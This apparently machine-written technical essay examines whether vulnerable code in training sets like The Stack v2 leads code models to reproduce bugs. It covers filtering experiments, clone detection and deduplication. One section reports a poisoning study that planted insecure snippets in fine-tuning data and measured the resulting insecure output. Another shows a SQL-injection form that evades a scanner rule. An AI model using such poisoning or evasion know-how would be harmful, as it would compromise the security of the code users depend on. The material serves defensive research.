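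Searching 68 terabytes of code for tens of thousands of snippets would be slow, so the researchers used a tool called Data Portraits. It ignores spaces and line breaks, cuts each file into consecutive strips of 50 characters, and records every strip in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To record a strip, the tool computes several positions from its text and sets the bits there to 1. To look up a strip, it checks the same positions. If any bit is still 0, the tool never recorded the strip. If all are 1, the strip is almost certainly in the dataset, though other strips may have set the same bits by coincidence, giving a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. The filter takes up 90 gigabytes.

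A query must be at least 50 + 50 − 1 = 99 characters long to be certain of containing one whole strip, because the searcher doesn't know where the strips begin in a file. Many of the buggy statements are shorter than that, so Al-Kaswan and colleagues padded them with the code on either side. They used the search results to sort each pair into one of four exposure groups. The last column gives the mean number of commits between when the bug was introduced and when it was fixed.

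| In The Stack v2 | Pairs | Share | Mean commits until the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 11,286 | 67% | 4,735 |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 14% | 6,373 |
| Both versions | 2,169 | 13% | 9,328 |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 7% | 14,152 |

The dataset contained the fix alone about twice as often as the bug alone, which makes sense because it was collected from the latest version of each project. Old copies still got in, since the dataset contained only the bug for 1,109 pairs.

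The number of pairs with both versions is surprisingly high, since near-deduplication should usually have removed one of the two. Some pairs may come from copies that differed enough in other ways for both to survive. Others are probably test errors, because a matching strip can end before the place where the bug and the fix differ and so match both queries, even if the dataset contains only one version.

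The test also misses some exposure. If someone pasted the buggy statement into a file with different code around it, the padded query may not find it. A result of "neither version" means only that this particular text was absent, and the model may still have seen the same kind of mistake many times in other code.

### How exposure changed what the models wrote

For each pair, the researchers gave the model the code before the bug, generated five continuations, and checked whether any exactly matched the bug or the fix.

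In every exposure group, the models wrote the bug substantially more often than the fix. They wrote the bug most often when the training data contained only the bug, and least often when it contained neither version. Exposure to the fix made much less difference. When the data contained only the fix, the StarCoder2 models wrote the fix modestly more often, and SmolLM3 wrote it little or no more often. When the data contained both versions, the StarCoder2 models wrote the bug about as often as when it contained only the bug. Results were similar across the three sizes of StarCoder2.

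The higher rate for bugs in the training data is consistent with memorisation, but memorising these particular lines can't be the whole explanation, because the models also preferred the bug in the 11,286 pairs where the test found neither version.

The effect of exposure, measured by the models' token probabilities, also varied with the type of bug. For wrong numbers, the models gave a higher probability to whichever version had been in the training data. For wrong operators, such as `<` where `<=` was correct, they gave a higher probability to the fix regardless of exposure. For errors with unary operators, such as a missing `!` (the Java symbol for "not"), they gave a higher probability to the bug even when only the fix had been in the training data. Some security flaws have the same form. An encryption key that is too short is a wrong number, and a permission check missing its `!` lets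 in the users it should block.

### Probability scores that favour the fix

Those token probabilities seem to contradict the generated code. Al-Kaswan and colleagues gave each model the code before the bug, recorded the probability of every token in the buggy statement and in the fixed one, and summarised each statement's probabilities in several ways. The table shows how often each summary favoured the fix for StarCoder2-7B.

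| Summary of the token probabilities | Only fix seen | Neither seen | Both seen | Only bug seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 68% | 76% | 73% | 78% |
| Highest | 58% | 63% | 65% | 70% |
| Geometric mean | 62% | 57% | 51% | 44% |
| Arithmetic mean | 60% | 54% | 49% | 38% |

By the first two measures, the model favours the fix in every group. The researchers take this to mean that the model has in some sense learned which version is right but can still produce the bug when it generates text.

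A simpler explanation is that the lowest probability has little to do with what a model writes. When a model samples text one token at a time, the chance that it writes a given statement is the product of the token probabilities:

P(statement) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a buggy statement has three tokens with probabilities 0.30, 0.95 and 0.95, and the fix has three with probabilities 0.40, 0.50 and 0.50. Comparing the lowest token probabilities favours the fix (0.40 against 0.30). But the model writes the bug with probability 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.27 and the fix with probability 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.10, so it produces the bug nearly three times as often. Sampling does not override a preference for the fix here, because the model assigns the bug the higher overall probability.

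There are two more reasons to distrust the measure. First, it favoured the fix most often when the model had seen only the bug, and it is hard to see how exposure to a bug could teach a model to prefer the fix. Second, length may partly explain this pattern, because a longer statement has more chances to include an unlikely token, and the fix was longer in 59% of the fix-only pairs but only 48% of the bug-only pairs.

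The lowest probability also seems unable to distinguish many bugs from their fixes. A bug and its fix often begin with the same tokens, and if the least likely token is among these, the two versions tie. For wrong numbers, with only the fix in the training data, Mellum-4B's lowest probability favoured the fix in 27 pairs and the bug in 8, while its geometric mean favoured the fix in 87 and the bug in 31. The other 83 pairs were presumably ties under the lowest probability.

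The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product in the formula, is closer to what the model does when it writes and agrees better with the generated code. Exposure to the bug alone lowered the preference for the fix by 13 percentage points, from 57% to 44%, compared with pairs where the model had seen neither version. Exposure to the fix alone raised it by only 5 points. For SmolLM3, the bug lowered it by 12 points and the fix did not raise it.

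Among pairs with neither version in the training data, the geometric mean of the token probabilities is slightly higher for the fix, but the models still wrote the bug more often. Length may again be the reason. Fixes tend to be longer than the bugs they replace, and the extra tokens make them less likely to be generated, but the geometric mean removes this penalty by taking the nth root.

### Long-lived bugs and natural mistakes

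The difference between the exposure groups may not be an effect of exposure, because the groups contain different bugs. Bugs in the bug-only group survived for 14,152 commits on average, three times as long as those in the group with neither version.

A long-lived bug has more time to spread into forks and copies, which makes it more likely to end up in a training set. It may also have lasted because it looks normal and readers overlooked it. A model that has learned what normal code looks like would tend to write such a bug even if it had never seen that particular file. Al-Kaswan and colleagues do not compare bugs of equal lifetime across their groups, so their results can't separate these two explanations. Jesse and colleagues found the same association in Codex. The bugs it repeated had taken developers a median of 265 commits to fix, compared with 106 for those where it wrote the fixed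 code. The number of commits also depends on how busy the project is, and busy projects may differ from quiet ones in other ways that affect a model.

Models may prefer these bugs, even when they haven't seen them in training, because of how researchers collect them. Every prompt ends where a programmer made a mistake. The preceding code made the mistake seem natural to that programmer, and it may also make a model likely to repeat it. The information needed to write the line correctly may be further down the file or in another file, neither of which was included in the prompt. Testing models only at such points would overestimate how often they write bugs in everyday use.

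The results also may not carry over to security, because few of the simple Java bugs are vulnerabilities. In the one replay that used real vulnerabilities, Copilot wrote the flaw and the fix almost equally often, while Codex wrote the simple bugs twice as often as their fixes. The languages and methods differed too, so the comparison is rough. The 19,944 blobs that Jahanshahi and Mockus found in The Stack v2 would suit an exposure test with security flaws, once someone had removed the files that never contained the flaw.

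The models in the exposure test were also small. Size made little difference among the StarCoder2 models, but the largest has only 15 billion parameters. GPT-4o's high rate of exact matches on Defects4J suggests that a leading commercial model may reproduce more of its training code, including both bugs and fixes.

If exposure did cause the differences between the groups, they would give a rough forecast of what filtering could achieve. Removing every buggy version from The Stack v2 would affect at most the 3,278 pairs in which the dataset contained the bug, or 19% of the total. The bug-only pairs would join the group with neither version, in which the models repeated the bug less often but still preferred it to the fix. Replacing the buggy files with fixed ones would move those pairs into the fix-only group, with a modest extra benefit over removal for StarCoder2 and almost none for SmolLM3.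 The forecast is too optimistic if long-lived bugs are simply easier to write, because the models would keep writing them after the files were removed.

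## Experiments that remove insecure code before training

Several research groups have directly tested the effect of insecure training code by fine-tuning the same model with and without insecure examples. They removed or planted insecure patterns, but no published test appears to have removed only code snapshots with known vulnerabilities.

### Fine-tuning with and without flagged functions

In the largest test, Improta and colleagues scanned millions of Python functions with Semgrep. They fine-tuned a pretrained 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder on 4,413,130 functions. Each example paired a description and the function's first line with the complete function. They then fine-tuned another copy of the pretrained model on the same data without the 219,723 functions that Semgrep had flagged and the 37,253 that it could not parse, which together made up 5.8% of the data.

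The researchers had kept 551,641 descriptions out of the training data. They then had both models and the original write functions for these descriptions, and checked the results with Semgrep.

| | Original model | Fine-tuned on all functions | Fine-tuned on cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions flagged | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with syntax errors | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| HumanEval problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |
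| Exact matches with the programmer's code | 3% | 11% | 11% |

Cleaning the training data reduced the share of flagged functions by 63% with almost no loss of working code. HumanEval has 164 Python problems with automatic tests, so a one-point difference is one or two problems, and the set is too small to reveal a modest loss. The exact-match results are more reassuring because they come from half a million functions. If the second model had avoided warnings by writing trivial code, its output would have matched the programmers' code less often.

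A Semgrep warning may not indicate a real security problem. Given a description of code to hash a vehicle's listing number, the model trained on everything used MD5, which Semgrep flagged as insecure, while the model trained on cleaned data used SHA-256. MD5 is unsafe for signatures because attackers can make two inputs with the same hash, but that weakness may not matter if a program only needs a short label for each listing.

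### Security warnings fell by 45%

Most of the issues Semgrep found were unrelated to security. Improta and colleagues report the total number of issues for each model and the percentage in each category, so the number of security issues can be estimated by multiplying the two. One model had about 5,030 (6.87% of 73,251), and another had about 2,760 (12.29% of 22,466).

| Type of issue | Original model | All functions | Cleaned data | Change from cleaning |
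|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 27,830 | 47,880 | 13,760 | −71% |
| Good practice | 28,580 | 18,390 | 4,620 | −75% |
| Security | 5,150 | 5,030 | 2,760 | −45% |
| Correctness | 1,120 | 1,880 | 1,280 | −32% |
| All issues | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 | −69% |

(The totals include a few performance and compatibility issues.)

Security issues fell from about 9.1 to 5.0 per thousand functions, a useful improvement but less than 5% of the issues that cleaning eliminated. Two-thirds of the reduction was in maintainability issues. In code from the model trained on the uncleaned data, these were mostly method calls missing their parentheses and `if` statements whose branches did the same thing. A lack of security rules doesn't explain the smaller fall in security issues, since 582 of Semgrep's 686 rules concerned security.

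Some of the remaining warnings may be unavoidable, however the training data is filtered. If a description asks for a function that loads a Python "pickle" file, a faithful answer uses the `pickle` library, which can run an attacker's code when it opens an untrusted file. A breakdown of the remaining issues by weakness class would show how common such cases are, but the paper gives only the total number of security issues.

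The experiment also doesn't show how well a filter limited to security problems would work. About 44,000 of the removed functions, or 1% of the training set, had a security problem. Removing only those might produce the same 45% reduction while keeping over 200,000 other functions. The reduction might also be smaller, because programmers who are careless about closing files may be careless about user input too, so removing their functions with other problems could have helped. Training a third model on everything except the functions flagged for security would settle this.

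### Where the odds ratio of 6.37 comes from

Improta and colleagues also report that the odds of getting a flagged function were six times higher from the model trained on everything. This could give the impression that cleaning made flagged functions six times rarer. In fact their share fell by a factor of 2.7, from 5.85% to 2.16%. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so the plain ratio of the two models' odds is

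(0.0585 / 0.9415) / (0.0216 / 0.9784) ≈ 2.8

The figure of 6.37 comes from a different comparison, McNemar's test for paired results, which the researchers used because both models wrote code for the same descriptions. The test uses only the *discordant pairs*, in which Semgrep flagged one model's function but not the other's.

The paper does not list these pairs, but its other figures are enough to estimate their number. Semgrep flagged about 20,360 more functions from the first model than from the second, so the counts of the two kinds of discordant pair must differ by that amount. The larger count must also be 6.37 times the smaller.

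| | Cleaned-data model flagged | Cleaned-data model not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full-data model flagged | 8,120 | 24,150 |
| Full-data model not flagged | 3,790 | 515,580 |

When only one of the two functions had a problem, it came from the model trained on everything 6.37 times as often as from the model trained on cleaned data (24,150 descriptions against 3,790). This is good evidence that cleaning worked in the intended direction, but the ratio leaves out the 8,120 descriptions for which both functions had a problem. The fall from 5.85% to 2.16% is a better summary of the change in the amount of flagged code. The ratio also isn't a measure of security, because the pairs include issues of every type.

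### Using the same tool to filter and to grade

The experiment used Semgrep both to select functions for removal and to check the model's output. The result is partly circular, because a flaw that Semgrep can't detect stays in the training data and isn't counted if it appears in the output.

Filtering could even teach a model to write the same flaw in a form that the tool misses. Suppose a rule recognises an unsafe database query only when the program joins the strings inside the call that runs it:

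```python
# The rule catches this, so the filter removes it
db.execute("SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# The rule misses this, so it stays in the training data
query = f"SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name = '{name}'"
db.execute(query)
```

Both versions allow SQL injection. The filtered data would contain only the second form, so a model trained on it might write that form more often. The number of warnings would then fall, but the programs would be just as easy to attack. The experiment provides no evidence that this happened on a large scale, but its measurements could not have detected it.

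To check for false alarms, the researchers inspected 400 randomly chosen issues by hand and judged 97.75% of them correct. Security issues were a minority, so probably only a few dozen of the 400 concerned security. The check also didn't measure how many flaws the tool missed, and a tool can miss many even when most of its warnings are correct. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of 114 papers, cites a detector with 189 rules for insecure code. The detector was correct for 96% of the code it flagged but found only 79% of the insecure code its rules were supposed to cover.

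Results with other techniques also suggest that the 45% is more likely to overstate the real gain than to understate it, though they do not come from tests of data filtering itself. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, re-ran many methods for improving generated code and compared them with a simple alternative: generating several answers and keeping the one that an analyser-based score ranks highest. The methods that changed a model's training clearly beat this alternative only on the issue counts of their own analysers. In a separate comparison, security techniques reduced warnings far more often than they increased the share of code that was both working and secure.

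A better test would check the output with a different analyser, or run the programs and attack them, as Akhoundali and colleagues did with file servers. The gain could be larger than Semgrep's count suggests if the removed functions also contained flaws Semgrep missed.

### What remained after cleaning

The second model still produced about 2,760 security issues, although its fine-tuning data contained none that Semgrep could detect. The remaining flaws most likely come from pretraining.

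DeepSeek-Coder's 2 trillion pretraining tokens were not cleaned for this experiment. The model saw each fine-tuning example once, and each was at most 1,024 tokens long, so fine-tuning used at most 4.5 billion tokens, less than 0.25% of the number used in pretraining.

Despite this imbalance, fine-tuning on the cleaned functions nearly halved the number of security issues. Fine-tuning on the unfiltered functions left it almost unchanged, at 5,030 compared with 5,150 for the original model. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) likewise found that models remained highly insecure after ordinary instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. A small final round of training can apparently make a model's code more secure, but only if somebody selects the examples with security in mind. This could help companies that can't afford to repeat pretraining.

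Filtering the pretraining data might not have a similar effect. The effect could be larger, because the model first learns most of its coding patterns in pretraining, or smaller, because later training on unfiltered code might bring the insecure patterns back.

Chance could also have influenced the comparison. The researchers trained each model only once, and even two runs on identical data would differ somewhat. Their statistical test covers variation between descriptions, not between training runs. They used the version of each model that did best on a separate validation set, which was the final version for the cleaned data but the second-to-last for the full data. The gap in flagged functions is probably too large for these differences to explain, but the size of the security effect is less certain. Repeating both runs several times would show how much the effect varies, and training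 a model after removing the same number of random functions would show whether dataset size contributed to it.

The first model could also have memorised flaws from functions that appeared in both the training and test sets, and removing the training copies would have prevented that. The experiment does not distinguish this from unlearning a general habit. It also tested only one small model and one programming language. *Clean Code, Better Models* (2025) provides some evidence that the approach works on other models. It cleaned "code smells", signs of poor design that make code hard to maintain, out of a fine-tuning dataset. Three models then produced between 61% and 83% fewer smells than after fine-tuning on the original dataset. But in the experiment by Improta and colleagues, maintainability improved much more than security, so these percentages are a poor guide to what a security filter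 would achieve.

### A second test with five prompts

Xia and Alalfi tested a filter aimed only at security. They trained one copy of CodeT5, an older code model, on the full dataset and another on the same data without the 6,965 functions that Bandit had flagged. They gave both models five short descriptions of tasks that programmers often get wrong. They submitted each description three times, but the answers never varied, so the experiment produced only five distinct outputs per model.

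| Task | Trained on all functions | Trained on filtered functions |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt a string | No encryption, only repeated checks | No encryption, only repeated checks |
| Check whether a user exists in a database | Query open to SQL injection | Query with safe placeholders |
| Run a shell command | Never runs the command | Never runs the command |
| Evaluate an expression | Does not work | Does not work |
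| Load data from a file | Safe format (JSON) | Safe format (JSON) |

The entire difference between the two models is one database query. If filtering had no effect and the models differed on one prompt by chance, the filtered model would do better half the time.

Even that query was hardly usable. It repeated the same condition many times, and the function around it returned "true" whenever the query ran without an error, whether or not the user existed. Xia and Alalfi describe their evidence as weak. They suggest the output may have been poor because they trained for only five passes through the data, cut inputs off at 1,024 characters, and removed the descriptions inside functions, which had been part of CodeT5's earlier training. Their result is consistent with filtering helping a lot or not at all.

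### Adding insecure examples in measured amounts

An experiment can also start with safe data and add flaws. Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, did this to study poisoning, in which an attacker plants insecure examples in a training set. They built a set of short Python snippets with descriptions and wrote a safe equivalent for each insecure snippet, so that they could replace safe versions with insecure ones without changing anything else.

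The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, CodeBERT and CodeT5+, and trained a third, Seq2Seq, from scratch. The training set had roughly 700 examples, of which between 5 and 40 (0.7% to 5.8%) were insecure. They reviewed the output by hand, which avoids using one tool for both filtering and grading. The table gives the share of insecure output when 20 training examples, or 2.9%, were insecure.

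| Type of flaw added | Seq2Seq | CodeBERT | CodeT5+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe handling of user input | 9% | 12% | 41% |
| Insecure configuration | 9% | 27% | 36% |
| Weak protection of data | 6% | 33% | 33% |

With no insecure examples, none of the three models wrote insecure code. For the two pretrained models, every five additional examples raised the insecure share by an average of 5.3 percentage points, and the share reached as high as 81%. Each percentage comes from only 33 or 34 outputs, so a single output changes it by about three points, but the share rose in all three models. This is the clearest evidence that insecure examples cause insecure output.

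Insecure examples made up 5.8% of the data when up to 81% of the output was insecure, but the models were tested only on descriptions that resembled those examples. The more relevant figure is therefore the share of insecure code among similar training examples, not in the whole dataset. For insecure configuration and for weak data protection, the researchers had 73 insecure snippets each, and each test used 33 descriptions. That apparently left 40 for training, the largest number they added. When they added 40, probably all of the closely relevant training examples were insecure. When they added 20, about half were, and the two pretrained models wrote insecure code 27% to 36% of the time.

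On this reading, the output depended on the share of insecure examples *in the relevant context*, as the next-token formula predicts. A filter that removes known-vulnerable snapshots should therefore barely affect database queries in general. But suppose `ledgerlib` has an unusual function for restoring backups, and most public code that calls it comes from old copies with a known flaw. Removing those copies, or replacing them with the fixed version, could change the code a model writes for restoring `ledgerlib` backups, even though the copies are a tiny fraction of the dataset.

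The models produced no insecure output at the lowest dose, but filtering would probably not work as well. Cotroneo and colleagues replaced each insecure example with a safe version of the same task instead of deleting it, so the models were trained on safe solutions to almost exactly the tasks in the test. Many outputs were also poor, and a function that does nothing useful may have nothing to exploit. The two pretrained models' code was on average less than 50% similar to the reference code.

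In 2023, the researchers thought that removing insecure examples with static analysers was mostly unfeasible, because scanning huge datasets would take too long and the tools they had in mind needed complete programs. Three of them later worked on the experiment that scanned 4.4 million functions with Semgrep, which can analyse fragments. Scanning time is therefore less of an obstacle than they expected, at least for simple rules.

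### Filters used before pretraining

Model developers already remove low-quality files before pretraining, and at least one team has removed insecure ones. *aiXcoder-7B* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter code model pretrained on 1.2 trillion tokens. The team scanned the source files with SonarQube, a tool that detects bugs, vulnerabilities and code smells, and deleted the problematic ones.

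Jiang and colleagues came close to the experiment that's needed when they trained aiXcoder-7B on files filtered with SonarQube, but they did not train a second model on the unfiltered files, and they report no security test of the first. They show that aiXcoder-7B completes code more accurately than other models of its size, solving 54.9% of HumanEval problems. They attribute this to the data, a new training objective and a better way of combining related files, so the SonarQube filter's contribution is unknown. The work does show that a team can remove files with an analyser at this scale and still obtain a capable model.

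*Seed-Coder* (2025) compared filtered with lightly filtered pretraining data. It had a language model rate code files from 0 to 10, trained a smaller model to imitate the ratings, and dropped the lowest-scoring files, about 10% of the total. But the comparison used general coding benchmarks, not security tests. A well-organised, readable file can still contain a SQL injection vulnerability, so filtering for quality does not necessarily remove insecure code.

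*Bridging Generation and Training* reports a pretraining experiment that isolated the effect of filtering out a different kind of defect, code that fails to compile. SwallowCode's developers removed such code from their dataset and kept the model design, number of training tokens, other data and training settings the same. The model trained on the filtered data wrote correct code more often. The runs continued training existing models for 50 billion tokens rather than starting from scratch. The result is only an analogy for security, because insecure code, unlike code that doesn't compile, often solves the task and fails only when someone attacks it.

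No published study appears to have compared models trained with and without insecure code and then measured the security of their output. *Bridging Generation and Training* links ten papers to the idea that models pick up vulnerable patterns from training data. The evidence it describes comes from searches of datasets, tests of model output, and an experiment in which researchers planted malicious hardware designs. It also calls for controlled experiments that vary one property of the data at a time. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a broad survey of code models, states that insecure output stems from pretraining data. That may well be true, but the experiments so far have not tested it.

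### How to test the removal of known-vulnerable snapshots

Simply training one model with the snapshots and one without would leave an important ambiguity, because two models can differ for reasons unrelated to the removed files. Randomly dividing the files between two models would largely avoid this:

1. Start with the 19,944 file versions that Jahanshahi and Mockus found in The Stack v2, discard those that never contained the flaw, and find all near-copies of the rest.
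2. Divide the vulnerabilities at random into two groups, X and Y, keeping all versions of a file in the same group.
3. Train model A on the dataset without the files in group X, and model B on the dataset without those in group Y. Keep everything else the same.
4. For every vulnerability, give both models the code that comes before the flaw, and count how often each writes the flaw, the fix or something else.

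Model A has seen the files in Y, and model B has seen those in X. If A_Y is the share of cases in group Y in which model A writes the flaw, and so on, the effect of exposure is

½ × [(A_Y − B_Y) + (B_X − A_X)]

Suppose model A writes the flaw in 36% of the Y cases and 30% of the X cases, while model B does so in 27% and 33%. The formula gives ½ × (9 + 3) = 6 percentage points. Model A is also three points worse than model B overall, but this doesn't affect the result because it raises the first bracket and lowers the second by the same amount. Random assignment also avoids the main weakness of the exposure study by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, in which the bugs that models had seen were longer-lived than the others, because long-lived flaws would be about equally common in both groups.

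This would measure how much removal reduces the reproduction of particular flaws. To find out whether it also makes new code safer, researchers would need to train at least four more models: one on everything, one without the known-vulnerable snapshots, one with fixed versions in their place, and one with an equal number of randomly chosen files removed. A fifth, trained without files that an analyser flags for insecure patterns, would let them compare the two kinds of filter. The researchers would have each model write new programs, then test those programs for correct behaviour and resistance to attack.

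The second question is much harder to answer because the expected effect is so small. The share of database queries that are unsafe is expected to fall only from 70% to 69.9%. Each model would have to write about 3.3 million queries to give an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the 5% significance level, and random differences between training runs would probably hide it anyway. Detecting a fall from 30% to 27% in the reproduction of known flaws would take only about 3,500 test cases per model. A test of new code that found no difference could still set a useful upper limit on the benefit.

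Continuing to train an existing model would take less computation, but a model such as StarCoder2 may already have been trained on the files. Training from scratch is practical at a small scale. A model with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens needs about 8 × 10²⁰ calculations, using the common estimate of six per parameter per token. A dozen A100 graphics processors running at typical efficiency would finish in about six days. A university laboratory could train both models in the main comparison in two weeks, though a larger model might memorise more of the files and show a bigger effect.

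## Copies and flaws that a training-data filter misses

Training a model without known-vulnerable code requires finding that code first, including copies that developers have edited. The available filters compare whole files, file histories, single functions or patterns in the code. Each misses copies that another would catch, and some flaws get past all of them.

Suppose the original `ledgerlib` repository has the repaired `accounts.py`, and 200 other projects have copies of the file. Somebody has applied the fix to 20 of the copies. The other 180 still contain the unsafe query:

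- 90 are identical to the last version before the fix.
- 40 are identical to one of four older versions.
- 30 have edits, but `find_account` itself differs at most in its comments, spacing or variable names.
- 20 have a rewritten `find_account` that still joins the strings unsafely.

### Exact hashes and version history

The simplest filter computes the hash of the version that the fix replaced and deletes every file with the same hash. It catches the first 90 copies and misses the other 90. Its great advantage is speed. He and colleagues used exact hashes in World of Code because methods that look for similar code don't scale to billions of blobs. About 2.2 billion of the blobs in World of Code, or 7.4%, occur in more than one project.

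A filter that follows the file's history backwards also catches the 40 older copies. Searching the histories of other projects, as Jahanshahi and Mockus do, can also catch a few edited copies whose owners later fixed them in a commit that mentions the CVE number. If this search catches five edited copies, 45 flawed copies remain.

Nobody has measured what share of the flawed copies in a training set these two filters catch. Research on *code clones*, pieces of code that are the same or similar, gives a rough idea. For *Recurring Vulnerability Detection* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), three security experts spent about 2,000 hours assembling 4,569 cases in which a known vulnerability recurred in other code. Of these, 28% were identical to the original and 63% differed substantially. *MOVERY* (Woo, Hong and colleagues, 2022) reports that 91% of the vulnerable clones found in ten popular programs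 differed in syntax from the published vulnerable function.

Exact matching probably works better on training data than these figures suggest. Some of the differences arose because the original project changed between releases, and a version-history filter can handle those. Popular programs also have developers who adapt the code they copy, whereas many public repositories are dormant forks that nobody has edited. The earlier finding that 94% of copied vulnerable files never changed can't show how many copies exact matching would miss, because that search began with exact hashes and could not find a file that someone had edited before committing it.

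### Matching functions instead of files

A file's hash changes if a developer adds an unrelated function at the bottom. Comparing functions one at a time avoids this problem. VUDDY, one of the first tools to do this, removes the comments from each function, replaces details such as variable names with placeholders, and hashes the result. In the example, it catches the 30 copies whose `find_account` has only superficial changes, but it would miss a copy with even one extra statement inside the function.

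Researchers commonly sort clones into four types, which Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, define as follows:

| Type | How the copy differs | Does a normalised function hash catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spacing, comments and layout | Yes |
| 2 | Names, data types or fixed values as well | Usually |
| 3 | Added, deleted or modified statements | No |
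| 4 | Different code that does the same thing | No |

More tolerant tools compare only the statements involved in the flaw and its fix. They report a function if it resembles the vulnerable version and lacks the fix. Such a tool might catch 14 of the 20 rewritten copies. But even tolerant tools can miss fairly small edits. *VulCoCo* (2025) describes a case in radare2, a program for analysing software. The developers had changed a vulnerable function's name and formatting but left the unsafe logic in place, and existing tools missed the function.

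The published accuracy figures vary widely. Woo and colleagues report that 96% of what their tool, MOVERY, flagged was really vulnerable (precision) and that it found 96% of the vulnerable clones in the test (recall). Two earlier tools reached at most 77% precision and 38% recall. Three years later, Cao and colleagues tested MOVERY and four other tools on their larger collection. Their own tool, AntMan, had a recall of 85%, at least 1.63 times that of any other tool, so MOVERY's recall on this collection was about 52% or lower. Each team's tool did best in its own test, so AntMan's recall may also be lower on other code.

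### Fixed code that looks vulnerable

A fix often changes so little that a clone detector can't tell the repaired function from the flawed one. In *Similar but Patched Code Considered Harmful*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran four detectors on versions and forks of the Linux kernel and the database Redis. Security professionals checked all 470 functions the detectors flagged and found only 112 vulnerable, so 76% of the warnings were false. Even a simple function hash was wrong in 32 of 53 cases.

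A function can match the vulnerable version exactly and still be safe. In September 2019, Linux developers fixed CVE-2019-19073 by releasing a block of memory after a timeout. They reverted the change the following April because another function already dealt with that memory, so the original, supposedly vulnerable code was correct. Reverted fixes like this accounted for 126 of the false warnings.

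Tan and colleagues eliminated 233 of the 358 false warnings by checking each function's history for the fix, without discarding any real vulnerabilities. Most of the others involved functions that resembled a vulnerable one but could never meet the conditions for an attack. A dataset builder could make the same check for copies with a public history, but not for a file that someone pasted in after it had been fixed elsewhere.

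The error rate also depends on how well the code is maintained. Every warning about the current main version of Linux was false, because its maintainers had already dealt with the flaws. In Birdisle, a fork of Redis, one detector was right in 49 of 53 cases. Old forks in a training set are probably more like Birdisle, so the 76% figure is likely too pessimistic for them.

Many of the false warnings concern repaired functions, so filtering on them removes examples that show a model how to avoid the flaw. Losing a few thousand safe files from a dataset of hundreds of millions would hardly matter if they were a random selection.

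Speed is another obstacle. *FIRE*, which presents another detector, rates VUDDY as much faster than MOVERY but unable to handle changes in syntax. One solution is to follow a quick search with a careful comparison, as Gurioli and colleagues do to trace generated code back to The Stack v2. Their system represents each snippet as a list of numbers, retrieves the 100 nearest snippets, and compares only those in detail. It worked about as well as a full comparison for fragments of 30 tokens, and up to 5.4% better for fragments of 60 tokens or more. They tested it on at most 100,000 snippets and did not look for vulnerabilities, but a dataset builder could use the same method to search for near-copies of each known-vulnerable function.

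### What each filter leaves behind

A static analyser doesn't need an original to compare with, but it catches only flaws it has a rule for. If it has a rule for joining strings inside a database call, it catches all 160 copies in which `find_account` is essentially unchanged. It might also catch 12 of the 20 rewritten copies, missing the other eight because the developer builds the query in a separate step.

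| Filter | Identical to last flawed version (90) | Identical to an older version (40) | Superficial edits (30) | Rewritten function (20) | Flawed copies left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Version history across projects | 90 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 45 |
| Function hash | 90 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Tolerant function matching | 90 | 40 | 30 | 14 | 6 |
| Static analyser with a suitable rule | 90 | 40 | 30 | 12 | 8 |
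| Static analyser without one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 180 |

The counts for edited copies are assumptions, since nobody has tested all these filters on the same training data. The tolerant matcher would probably also delete some of the 20 repaired copies. The first four filters all require a published fix, so they could not catch the path traversal mistake in thousands of small file servers, because there was never a single original to repair.

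Even a perfect filter for source files would miss copies in other parts of the training data. StarCoder2's training data also included pull requests, programming notebooks, and questions and answers from Stack Overflow. A pull request that repairs `accounts.py` contains both the unsafe query and the correction, because it shows what the developer changed. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, gave the original version of each file in a pull request a 20% chance of appearing in full. A Stack Overflow answer may contain the flaw without a correction for the model to learn from.

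### How near-deduplication can keep the flawed version

Most modern code datasets go through near-deduplication, whether or not anyone filters them for security. If a flawed file has 2,000 distinct five-token sequences and the fix replaces 20 of them, the flawed and fixed versions share 1,980 of the 2,020 sequences found in either file. Their similarity is 0.98, far above the threshold of about 0.7 that The Stack v2 uses to identify near-duplicates.

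More generally, if a file has n runs and the fix replaces k of them with the same number of new ones, the similarity is

J = (n − k) / (n + k)

The similarity stays at 0.7 or above until the fix replaces about 18% of the runs. A typical security fix replaces a much smaller share of a long file, but it can reach 18% in a short one. If a file has 100 runs and the fix replaces 20 of them, the similarity is 80/120, or 0.67, and the dataset may keep both versions.

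BigCode prefers files from popular repositories, which often helps because a well-known project usually has more stars than its forks and its latest version has the fix. The rule fails when a small library's code is copied into a large project. If `ledgerlib` has 3,000 stars and a web framework with 20,000 stars contains the old `accounts.py`, the rule keeps the framework's flawed copy and discards the repaired original. This may be fairly common, because at least half of copied files come from small or medium-sized projects. BigCode breaks ties by commit date, but this doesn't solve the problem, since a busy repository can contain a very old file.

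Other developers' rules differ:

- *Granite Code Models* (2024), which describes a family of code models from IBM, first removes exact duplicates and then keeps one file from each group of near-duplicates, also at a similarity of 0.7.
- *UltraData-Code* (2026) keeps half of each group, ranking files first by their repository's stars and then by when the repository was created.

If 196 of the 201 versions of `accounts.py` are in one group, the second rule keeps 98 of them. At most 21 of those can contain the fix, so at least 77 are flawed.

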